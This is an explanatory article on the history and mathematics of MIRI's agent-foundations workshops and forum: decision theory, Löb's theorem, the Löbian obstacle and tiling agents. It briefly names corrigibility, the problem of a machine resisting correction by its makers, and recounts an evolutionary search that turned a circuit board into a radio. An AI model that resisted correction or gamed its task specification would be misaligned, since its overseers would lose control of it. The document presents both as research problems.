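# Decision Theory at MIRI's Research Workshops and the Agent Foundations Forum

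## The questions and the logic behind them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to ensure that machines more capable than people act in people's interests. From November 2012 it did much of this work at small research workshops, and later also on a public website, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where mathematicians and programmers posted short technical results. Its researchers call the subject agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about should reason and make decisions. Decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another, is a large part of it.

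As the Singularity Institute, MIRI also ran rationality training and a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It gave up both at about the time it changed its name. When it announced the new name in January 2013, it described a shift toward technical research (MIRI, 2013). The worry behind the shift was about a machine that rewrites its own program. A system good enough at programming could repeatedly improve the part of itself that does the programming. Its makers could inspect the first version, but whether the hundredth still pursued the goals they had chosen would depend on how well each version evaluated its replacement. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) described the goal as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values".

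In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's research agenda, the MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not settle the matter. They recalled an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillating circuit. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have shown this. Before anyone built a very capable system, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem it ought to solve. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess, in which an ideal player searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but it is hard to explain why a chess program's shortcut should work without knowing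 the full search it replaces. They granted that application has come before theory in many fields, but thought that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

Other reasons were more practical. Some open problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could state them precisely, and MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematics eventually. Mathematicians could work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records another motive. One participant thought that nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some strategic insights would come only from attempting it. These are decent reasons to expect progress on the mathematics,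 but they are not evidence that it would fit the machines people eventually built.

### Three questions

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager who is better at business than she is. She can't vet him by working out every decision he will make, because if she could do that she would not need him. She has to trust his way of reasoning. A program deciding whether to install a smarter version of itself is in the same position. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than they are. The program could try to argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too, but this argument fails in formal logic. The question is then how a reasoner can trust itself, or something like itself. Computer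 scientists still work on related problems. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin (2026) proposes that programs able to modify themselves should have to attach a proof to every modification.

Another question is what probabilities an agent should assign to mathematical facts that it has not worked out. It can make sensible guesses about them, but standard probability theory has no place for such guesses, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine works and still have no idea where the ball will come out. They call this state logical uncertainty. An agent is in it whenever it predicts what a piece of software will do, and most of all when that software is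 the agent itself.

The remaining question is how a person should choose when others have already acted on a good guess about the choice. Suppose a man asks a friend for a loan. She knows him well and will lend only if she expects him to repay her. Once he has the money, he would be richer if he kept it, but if she can tell that he would keep it, he never gets the loan. *Welcome, new contributors!*, the post that opened the forum to outsiders in March 2015, listed such cases among its main topics and warned that the tools of classical game theory and decision theory give poor recommendations in them.

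All three difficulties come from placing the agent inside its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and it contains no copy of him. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to improve. It is bigger than she is, so she can't hold a full model of it, and it may contain copies of her. She is also made of parts that she can alter. MIRI wanted to understand agents like Emmy as well as theorists already understood agents like Alexei.

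### Proofs about proofs

MIRI's researchers began with agents that rely on proofs, because logicians already knew a great deal about what a formal system can prove about itself. A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms and some rules for deriving new sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include induction. Peano arithmetic can express statements about what any given computer program will do.

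It is also enough to express statements about Peano arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number. The claim that one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another then becomes an ordinary claim about two numbers, and so does the claim that some such proof exists. Logicians write □φ for "the system has a proof of φ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three facts about □ that the logician Martin Löb isolated:

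- If the system proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- The system proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does its conclusion.
- The system proves □φ → □□φ. If φ has a proof, then the fact that it has one also has a proof.

Sentences that refer to themselves come from Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, the lemma provides a sentence that the system proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If the property is "not provable", the result is a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G. If the system proved G, it would also prove □G, by the first of Löb's facts, and ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since G is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists, G is true.

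Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies this to consistency. The symbol ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5. A system is consistent when it has no proof of ⊥, written ¬□⊥. By the theorem, a consistent formal system containing Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability, the opposite of Gödel's sentence, is provable. Three years later Löb proved a general theorem that if a system proves □φ → φ, it proves φ. Henkin's sentence meets this condition, so it is provable. The formula □φ → φ means that if φ is provable, then φ is true. People who trust Peano arithmetic accept this for every φ, since they believe that it proves only truths. Yet Peano arithmetic itself proves the formula only in the trivial cases where it also proves φ.

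The proof starts from the assumption that the system proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

1. If ψ had a proof, the system would also prove □ψ → φ (which is what ψ amounts to) and □ψ (by the first fact), and from these it would get φ. Löb's facts let the system go through this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
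2. By assumption the system proves □φ → φ. Chaining the two gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. The system has therefore proved ψ, and by the first fact it proves □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → φ it derives φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. The online discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates this with 2 + 2 = 5. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, the sentence "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is logically equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". A system that proved the first sentence would also prove the second, and then, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 2 + 2 = 5.

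Suppose the self-rewriting machine will approve a successor that uses the same axioms and acts only on what it can prove. To rely on the successor's proofs without seeing them, the machine needs □φ → φ for sentences it has not itself proved, and Löb's theorem rules that out. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote the introduction that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, said more broadly that the theorem constantly appears in the institute's papers because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

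In 1976 Robert Solovay made □ easy to work with by proving that a small logic called GL captures everything Peano arithmetic can prove about provability in formulas built only from □ and connectives such as "and" and "not". GL's distinctive axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. A computer can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL. It can also eliminate self-reference. Given p ↔ ¬□p, the pattern of Gödel's sentence, a known procedure returns the statement of consistency, ¬□⊥. Researchers who define programs by what those programs can prove about one another can therefore calculate what the programs will do.

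### Newcomb's problem

Most decision theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each available action a, the agent lists the possible outcomes o, multiplies the value U(o) of each outcome by its probability if she takes that action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. The disagreement is over the word "if", and a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 illustrates it. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

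| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, "if" expresses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent weights each outcome by its probability given the action taken. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is equally strong evidence that box B is empty, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only box B and usually receives $1,000,000.

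Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. The agent imagines changing her action while everything it does not cause, including the contents of box B, stays the same. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both, and since the predictor predicted this, she typically leaves with $1,000.

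The smoking lesion, another standard puzzle, is a reason to doubt the evidential theory. In it, a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. The causal agent smokes. On the usual account, the evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure for no gain in health. Some refined versions of the evidential theory recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Many causal theorists conclude that one-boxing is the same mistake as abstaining, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

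Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reply, that the two problems differ even by the causal theory's own standards. Suppose a causal agent could bind herself before the predictor makes a prediction and before the cancer takes hold. She would bind herself to take one box, since this causes the predictor to fill it, but not to avoid smoking, since this would achieve nothing. This does not prove that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are filled, and some causal theorists accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself to an act that would later be irrational.

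### When the predictor can read the program

The story needs an implausibly good psychologist if the agent is human, but only a copy of the code if the agent is software. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A program that follows causal decision theory treats the other's move as fixed and defects, since defecting gains it one point whatever the other does. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could never have acted differently from each other. The same problem arises with imperfect copies. If the opponent matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

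Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both are working and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336. Similarly, a predictor who runs the agent's program, or reasons accurately about it, computes the same function as the agent. The agent's hand moves too late to change what is in the boxes, but the function's output determines both what the hand does and what the predictor expected. The agent therefore asks what would follow if this computation returned "one box".

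Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent could only partly fix this problem by rewriting its own decision procedure. Suppose it learns that someone will copy it tomorrow and set it against the copy. It will rewrite itself today to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will earn 2 instead of 1. If the copying has already happened, it will leave its code alone, reasoning that a change now would affect only one of the two programs. The rewritten agent does well against predictors who study it from now on, but anyone who obtained its original program earlier and can work out that it would pay can still blackmail it. Causal decision theory therefore lacks what MIRI's researchers call reflective consistency, since an agent using it would choose to replace it.

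Two proposals from before the workshops tried to do better. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation occurs. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), the agent does what it "would have pre-committed to" before observing anything, in the words of Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Under both theories, the agent must consider its own program returning an answer that, mathematically, it does not return. When Soares and Fallenstein surveyed the field in 2014, nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of how to do that.

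## How the workshops and the forum worked

People had been discussing that problem since 2010 on a private email list that grew out of a decision theory workshop MIRI held in March of that year. Yudkowsky, Dai, Gary Drescher, Stuart Armstrong and Anna Salamon attended the workshop, and about a dozen others came for part of it. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, credited the list with much of the recent progress on timeless and updateless decision theory, most of it made by people who did not work for MIRI.

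Outsiders could not read the list. In April 2010 Drescher used it to pose a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", about an agent powerful enough to simulate whoever is predicting it. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the puzzle stayed private until Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011.

### The working workshops

MIRI held the November 2012 workshop as an experiment. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent eight days in Berkeley working on a single approach to the Löbian obstacle. They proved the main result of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a partial way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Because of this success, MIRI decided to hold more workshops.

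In April 2013 MIRI held a much larger workshop, gathering as many people and open problems as it could to find out which problems were tractable and which people to invite back. It had planned to host twelve people for nine days and then only the original four, but people came and went, and five stayed for the full three weeks. The participants made the most progress on Christiano's work on truth, Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and Benya Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. The later workshops were shorter and covered fewer subjects.

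MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the meetings up to July 2018. The main ones were:

| Date | Length | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 8 days | 4 | Löbian obstacle, truth and probability |
| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| July 2013 | 7 days | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| September 2013 | 7 days | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 7 days | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical uncertainty |
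| December 2013 | 7 days | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logic and probability |
| May 2014 | 9 days | 9 | Decision theory, trust in successors |
| May–August 2015 | six of 3 days | 9–11 each | Introductions to decision theory (three), logical uncertainty (two) and Vingean reflection (one) |
| April 2016 | 3 days | 8 | Self-reference in type theory and theorem provers |
| May–June 2016 | four of 1–2 days | 14–20 each | Colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI |
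| August 2016 | 3 days | 9 | Decision theory, logical counterfactuals |
| August 2016–April 2017 | four of 2–3 days | 8–17 each | Machine learning and AI safety |
| November 2016 | 3 days | 13 | Various agent foundations problems |
| March 2017 | 2 days | 11 | Agent foundations, for newcomers |
| November 2017 | 2 days | 10 | MIRI's agenda and Christiano's research |
| July 2018 | 3 days | 13 | Open problems, for research interns |

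Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI held the 2013 workshops to find people it could hire, expose more researchers to its research problems and make progress on those problems. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. Anyone with a strong mathematics background could apply, and between June and December 2013 MIRI received 227 serious applications. It had marked 60 applicants as promising by the end of the year, and 23 of those attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

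MIRI (2013) announced Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, all regulars on the email list, as participants in the September 2013 workshop, along with academics such as Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California. The participants drew up well-posed problems in decision theory, extended LaVictoire's work and made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory.

The workshops worked well for recruiting. Nate Soares, who was then at Google, taught himself the mathematics from several textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses, came to the December 2013 workshop, and was running the institute eighteen months later. Muehlhauser was less happy about the second aim, since the newcomers had done less independent work afterward than he had hoped. He also wanted more experienced participants. Of the 35 researchers who attended in 2013, 15 had a doctorate and three held a university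 faculty post, and almost all were under 30 with few publications. Older researchers would have been more likely to know the related literature and how to get a paper through peer review.

He also found earlier academic work on every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, which supported MIRI's hope that outsiders could contribute without sharing its concerns. But he thought that the most useful new work had come from people who had AI in mind, because others drifted toward nearby questions that were of no use to MIRI. This second claim is hard to check, since MIRI itself judged what was useful, but it may have influenced the guest list. All nine participants MIRI (2014) announced for the May 2014 workshop were veterans.

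### Getting results onto paper

Muehlhauser's comparison of 2013 with earlier years suggests that writing was a large part of the difficulty. He thought MIRI had published about as much research progress in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. But he also said that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had done far more in the earlier period than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013.

Yudkowsky brought a draft of his and Herreshoff's paper on the Löbian obstacle to the April 2013 workshop, revised it heavily in light of what happened there and released it in June. Publishing it took about two months of researchers' time, which was a lot for an institute that had one full-time researcher at the end of the year. For the next problem, MIRI tried having Yudkowsky pour out his thoughts to a Facebook group, from which Rob Bensinger and others wrote explanatory posts. Other results were delayed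 much longer. In MIRI's list of workshops, the entries for July and September 2013 still described results as "being written up" after MIRI had added the July 2018 meeting, though some of this apparent delay may only mean that MIRI had neglected the page.

Participants in the December 2013 workshop tried another remedy, setting aside time during the week and in the days just after it to write up their results in rough form while they were fresh. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) presented the seven resulting short reports. Fallenstein wrote three of them, and Yudkowsky, Soares, Jeremy Hahn and Nisan Stiennon wrote one each. MIRI noted that several built on the July and November workshops and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between.

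A published paper could also bring an outsider to a workshop. The mathematician Nik Weaver had written a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and on the first day of the December workshop he gave a tutorial on it. Fallenstein then wrote a response to Weaver's proposal.

Rough reports dealt with the delay, but they did little to help readers who did not already know why anyone cared about the result. A year later, Fallenstein was still complaining of a backlog. The technical results were not especially hard to write up, but it was hard to explain why they mattered and give enough context for a report to stand on its own.

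### The 2014 agenda

MIRI held no workshop on its list between May 2014 and May 2015. During that year its researchers wrote the research agenda and a set of papers on the separate problems. When the forum opened to outsiders, *Welcome, new contributors!* listed six problems from the agenda, with a paper for each:

- decision theory
- logical uncertainty
- Vingean reflection
- reflective world-models, meaning descriptions of the world that include the agent making them
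- corrigibility, the problem of building a machine that does not resist correction by its makers
- value learning, or how a machine could find out what people value when they cannot specify it themselves

Much of what MIRI organised afterwards followed this list. The forum's rules on subject matter referred to it, and each introductory workshop in 2015 took up one of its topics. The papers also gave people elsewhere something specific to work on. In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) told a small group in Waterloo, Ontario, that the new overview of logical uncertainty listed eight properties one might want from probabilities over mathematical statements. He proposed checking which of these properties each known scheme had.

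### The forum

Before the forum existed, such discussions took place publicly on LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality, where the subject had never been entirely on topic. *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) and the discussion below it record one reason for moving. When MIRI sent academics to LessWrong to read about decision theory, the academics wondered why people on the same site were talking about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI asked LessWrong's readers to suggest a name for the new forum, and wanted to avoid words like "friendly" and "normative", which might make its researchers sound like technophobes or moral philosophers.

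Slepnev got the project started, and Fallenstein built the site with Elliott Jin and Alice Monday. Fallenstein's *Welcome!* (2014) explained that anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post or comment. Fallenstein hoped MIRI could announce results there without explaining everything from the beginning each time, because readers would already share the background assumptions. The first members were veterans of the email list, which the forum replaced.

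An early forum post brought into public a related idea that had gone unpublished for more than a year and a half. In *Topological truth predicates*, posted on 15 November 2014, Fallenstein (2014) set out a model of ideal reasoners who live in a world containing others like themselves. Christiano commented that he liked the model but feared that few people would be able to follow it in that form. He added that in March 2013 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed a presentation better suited to computer scientists, and that he had since worked on it with Jessica Taylor.

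The forum opened to new contributors on 18 March 2015. MIRI noted in its announcement that members had already been posting for several months. Their posts included Slepnev on logical causality, Fallenstein on a working version of updateless decision theory, and Christiano on stable self-improvement. Within four days, contributors had added summaries of recent work on three subjects, with links, to help newcomers catch up.

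New contributors to the forum earned privileges in stages. The idea came from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, whose founders had advised MIRI. An outsider could sign in through Facebook and post a link to work published elsewhere. Only members could see the link until two of them had liked it. Outsiders who linked to good work of their own could then become members and write posts directly.

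The limits on subject matter caused more argument than the limits on membership. At first the organisers excluded anything that could not yet be usefully modelled in mathematics. A LessWrong reader objected that this could exclude the work of turning a vague question into an exact one, and encourage people to dress up vague ideas in symbols. The organisers changed the rule to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead. They also excluded general advances in AI and machine learning, general mathematical logic, futurism and effective altruism, except where these bore directly on one of the forum's problems.

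Another reader was astonished that a forum about AI safety would turn away posts about AI. He argued that theory and practice usually advance together, and that researchers would learn more from a recommendation engine that kept to its makers' values than from idealised machines with unlimited computing power. A defender of the rules replied that a post on whether deep learning can learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well it performed on standard tasks would not. The reply is reasonable, and the rules kept the forum readable for mathematicians, but they also left it with few people who built AI systems and could have told the theorists which of their assumptions were likely to fail.

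The site remained in use until the AI Alignment Forum replaced it and covered a broader subject. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the new forum's trial version to 10 July 2018 and its launch to 29 October.

### Bringing in newcomers

MIRI also paid for meetings that it did not run. Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and some friends had been calling their own gatherings "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI objected that this made them sound official and suggested "MIRIx", after the independently run TEDx talks. The programme, which MIRI (2014) launched in May 2014, reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organised their own workshops, and MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first one. A meeting could be several days of research on one problem, or friends reading a paper over snacks and going out to dinner. MIRI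 hoped to find people for its main workshops this way, and eventually to hire some of them. Its list of local groups came to include fifteen places, from Canberra to Zagreb. By 2024, MIRI had discontinued the programme.

*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes an ordinary session. Four people met in Waterloo on 7 February 2015 to discuss three papers on probabilities for mathematical statements, and spent most of the day on one of them. They worked out why its author had chosen a particular measure of distance between probability assignments. One member noticed a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat explained a fault in schemes closely related to one of Fallenstein's, and conjectured that Fallenstein's scheme had it too. He concluded that the group mostly needed to learn more logic, and offered to lecture.

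Three months later Eisenstat and Garrabrant were both at the first introductory workshop in Berkeley. Garrabrant was working at MIRI by August 2016, and Eisenstat by November 2017. At each of the six introductory workshops, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky spent three days on one topic with five to seven guests, and the group began joint projects. Of the 40 guests, 35 had not attended any earlier workshop on MIRI's list. The results usually appeared as forum posts. For example, the second workshop on decision theory led to *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, and the third to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

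In May 2015 Arif Ahmed and Huw Price hosted a separate week-long conference for philosophers at Cambridge on agents who predict their own choices. CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* lists MIRI among the conference's organisers and funders. In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda for AI safety as a whole, whose attendees, according to FHI, included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Christiano.

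In June 2015, just after Soares became executive director, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked him how MIRI measured its success. Soares first joked that it counted the friendly AIs it had produced. His serious answer included counts of forum posts, papers written and papers published, with separate counts for prestigious venues and for papers written with outside collaborators. He also listed conferences attended, research associates, people who had been to a workshop, outsiders who had produced a technical result, and the size of the research team. The team then had three members, and he hoped the summer's workshops would help him find more.

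Most of these numbers measure activity. Only one item, progress on the core technical problems, directly measures whether the work was succeeding, and Soares called it "very fuzzy", so he wanted the others as well. That is fair for research at such an early stage, but an institute could have done well on nearly all the other measures without getting any closer to a solution.

### The 2016 colloquium and the later meetings

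Soares had said he wanted more contact with mainstream academia, and the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI was MIRI's largest attempt to get it. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) lists talks on Wednesdays, Thursdays and Fridays, workshops at weekends, and days for open discussion. Anyone could apply to attend any part or to propose a talk. The scheduled speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

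The four workshops drew between 14 and 20 people each, according to MIRI, from universities and from companies such as Google and IBM. The first three were about making AI systems transparent, making them fail safely and specifying what people want from them. Only the fourth was close in subject to the workshops held before these four. It lasted a single day and was about agents that must take account of their effects on the world and on one another.

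MIRI resumed its working workshops on agent foundations that August, after a gap of more than two years. Each now lasted a long weekend, and most participants had attended earlier workshops. Alongside these, MIRI ran four workshops for people with a background in machine learning, on problems they could study in existing systems. In November 2017, Dai, Christiano and eight others met for a weekend to compare MIRI's agenda with Christiano's research, which he was by then doing at OpenAI. The last meeting on the list, in July 2018, brought together interns from MIRI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

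### Deciding where a result came from

The same people attended the workshops, wrote to the email list and posted on the forum, so it is easy to credit a venue with work that its members did elsewhere. One copy of MIRI's attendance list is also faulty. It lists the July 2013 participants under April 2013 as well, repeats one set of names for two meetings in 2017, and omits the August 2016 workshop. The correct copy lists twelve names for April 2013, which the original announcement confirms.

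Even a correct list shows only who attended, so the safe rule for everything that follows is to credit a result to a workshop or to the forum only where the paper or a record from the time does so. By this rule, the April 2013 workshop gets credit for improving LaVictoire's work on cooperating programs, but not for starting it. Updateless decision theory is credited to LessWrong and the email list, and Muehlhauser left most of the work on it out of his account of what MIRI had produced. One of the methods in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle goes back to work that Yudkowsky did between 2003 and 2009, years before the first of these workshops.

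## Can a reasoner trust itself?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, examines whether an agent that acts only on proofs can be a tiling agent. A tiling agent builds successors that share its important properties, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

The aim was reflective consistency. A reflectively consistent agent, given the chance to rewrite itself, would leave its way of reasoning and deciding as it was. This differs from both ordinary consistency and keeping one's goals. The causal agent that rewrites itself the day before someone copies it need not contradict itself, and it wants points as much after the rewrite as before, but it is not reflectively consistent because it abandons its way of choosing.

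*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between versions of an agent at different moments of decision. One version trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity and a particular set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property rarely tiles alone. If the argument that a machine will stay safe depends on how it weighs evidence, its way of weighing evidence has to last too.

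### The obstacle, step by step

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) splits an agent into two parts. The first, the suggester, may be clever but isn't fully trusted. It proposes an action, along with a proof in some formal system T that the action is worth at least as much as a default, such as doing nothing. The second part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. As long as T proves only truths, the agent does at least as well as the default.

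Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design that also uses T. The agent already knows that the successor's default is at least as good as its own, but it still has to show that the successor will do no worse than that default. Let φ(o, a) mean "after observing o, action a is worth at least as much as the successor's default".

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that after any observation o the successor will either take its default or take some action a for which T proves φ(o, a).
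2. If the successor takes its default, there is nothing more to show, since the default is worth as much as itself.
3. Otherwise the agent knows □φ(o, a) and needs φ(o, a). It can't tell in advance what the successor will observe or do, so it must prove □φ(o, a) → φ(o, a) for every o and a.
4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ(o, a) outright.
5. T would therefore prove that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as the default. The default would be the worst thing the successor could do.

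Step 5 is normally false, so a system that proves only truths will not prove it. The agent therefore cannot get past step 3 and rejects the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

If the agent's makers added the missing formulas to T as axioms, T would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent would accept any action, however bad.

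Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the rewrite would help. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it meets the same obstacle and a second one. By default, the machine continues unchanged and keeps using the theory T. Because it can't prove that T is consistent, it can't rule out that its unchanged self would accept a faulty proof that happens to lead to the best possible action. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

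Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that no realistic machine would reason about the physical world by formal proof alone, but they defended the model on two grounds. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which a machine must examine to be highly confident in its next version. Second, they expected similar problems in systems that do not use proofs, and already had one example. Critics have still doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice.

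### An agent with three levels of trust

T can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but a stronger system can. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the extra axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each formula φ. PA+2 adds the corresponding axioms for PA+1, and PA+3 adds them for PA+2.

An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, because the formula it needs at step 3 is one of its own axioms. That successor can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent that uses PA can approve only successors that use something weaker than PA.

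Starting with stronger axioms only postpones this limit. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and can rewrite itself seven times. The limit is awkward for a machine that is supposed to be improving, because each rewrite must produce a successor that can prove less than its predecessor.

### Hiding the level

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, which Yudkowsky revised in light of the April 2013 workshop, contains several attempts to get around the descent.

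One attempt is called parametric polymorphism, after the programming term for writing a single piece of code that works for inputs of any type. The agent's axioms mention a number κ without giving its value. Roughly, under these axioms, if the system proves something about κ, and κ is above zero, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. Every generation of agents can use exactly the same axioms, so no agent has to choose a visibly weaker system for its successor.

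The level still falls. If a successor's argument works only when κ is above 5, its parent can rely on it only when κ is above 6, and its grandparent only when κ is above 7. Fallenstein's *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, one of the December 2013 reports that MIRI lists, is named after this defect.

Fallenstein later worked with Ramana Kumar on a related idea, model polymorphism, using HOL, a logic that several proof-checking programs share. Kumar had shown that if HOL contains a model of set theory, it also contains a model of HOL. He and Fallenstein then found a simpler axiom that guarantees that this model of set theory exists. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, they presented the work at a 2015 conference on theorem proving and planned next to build toy agents that reason this way inside HOL.

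### The button that nobody presses

Another approach is to make the sequence of systems infinite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. An agent that uses T₀ installs a successor that uses T₁, which installs one that uses T₂, and so on indefinitely. All these theories are consistent, but they prove some false statements.

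Fallenstein and Soares illustrate why with an agent that wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will press it later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

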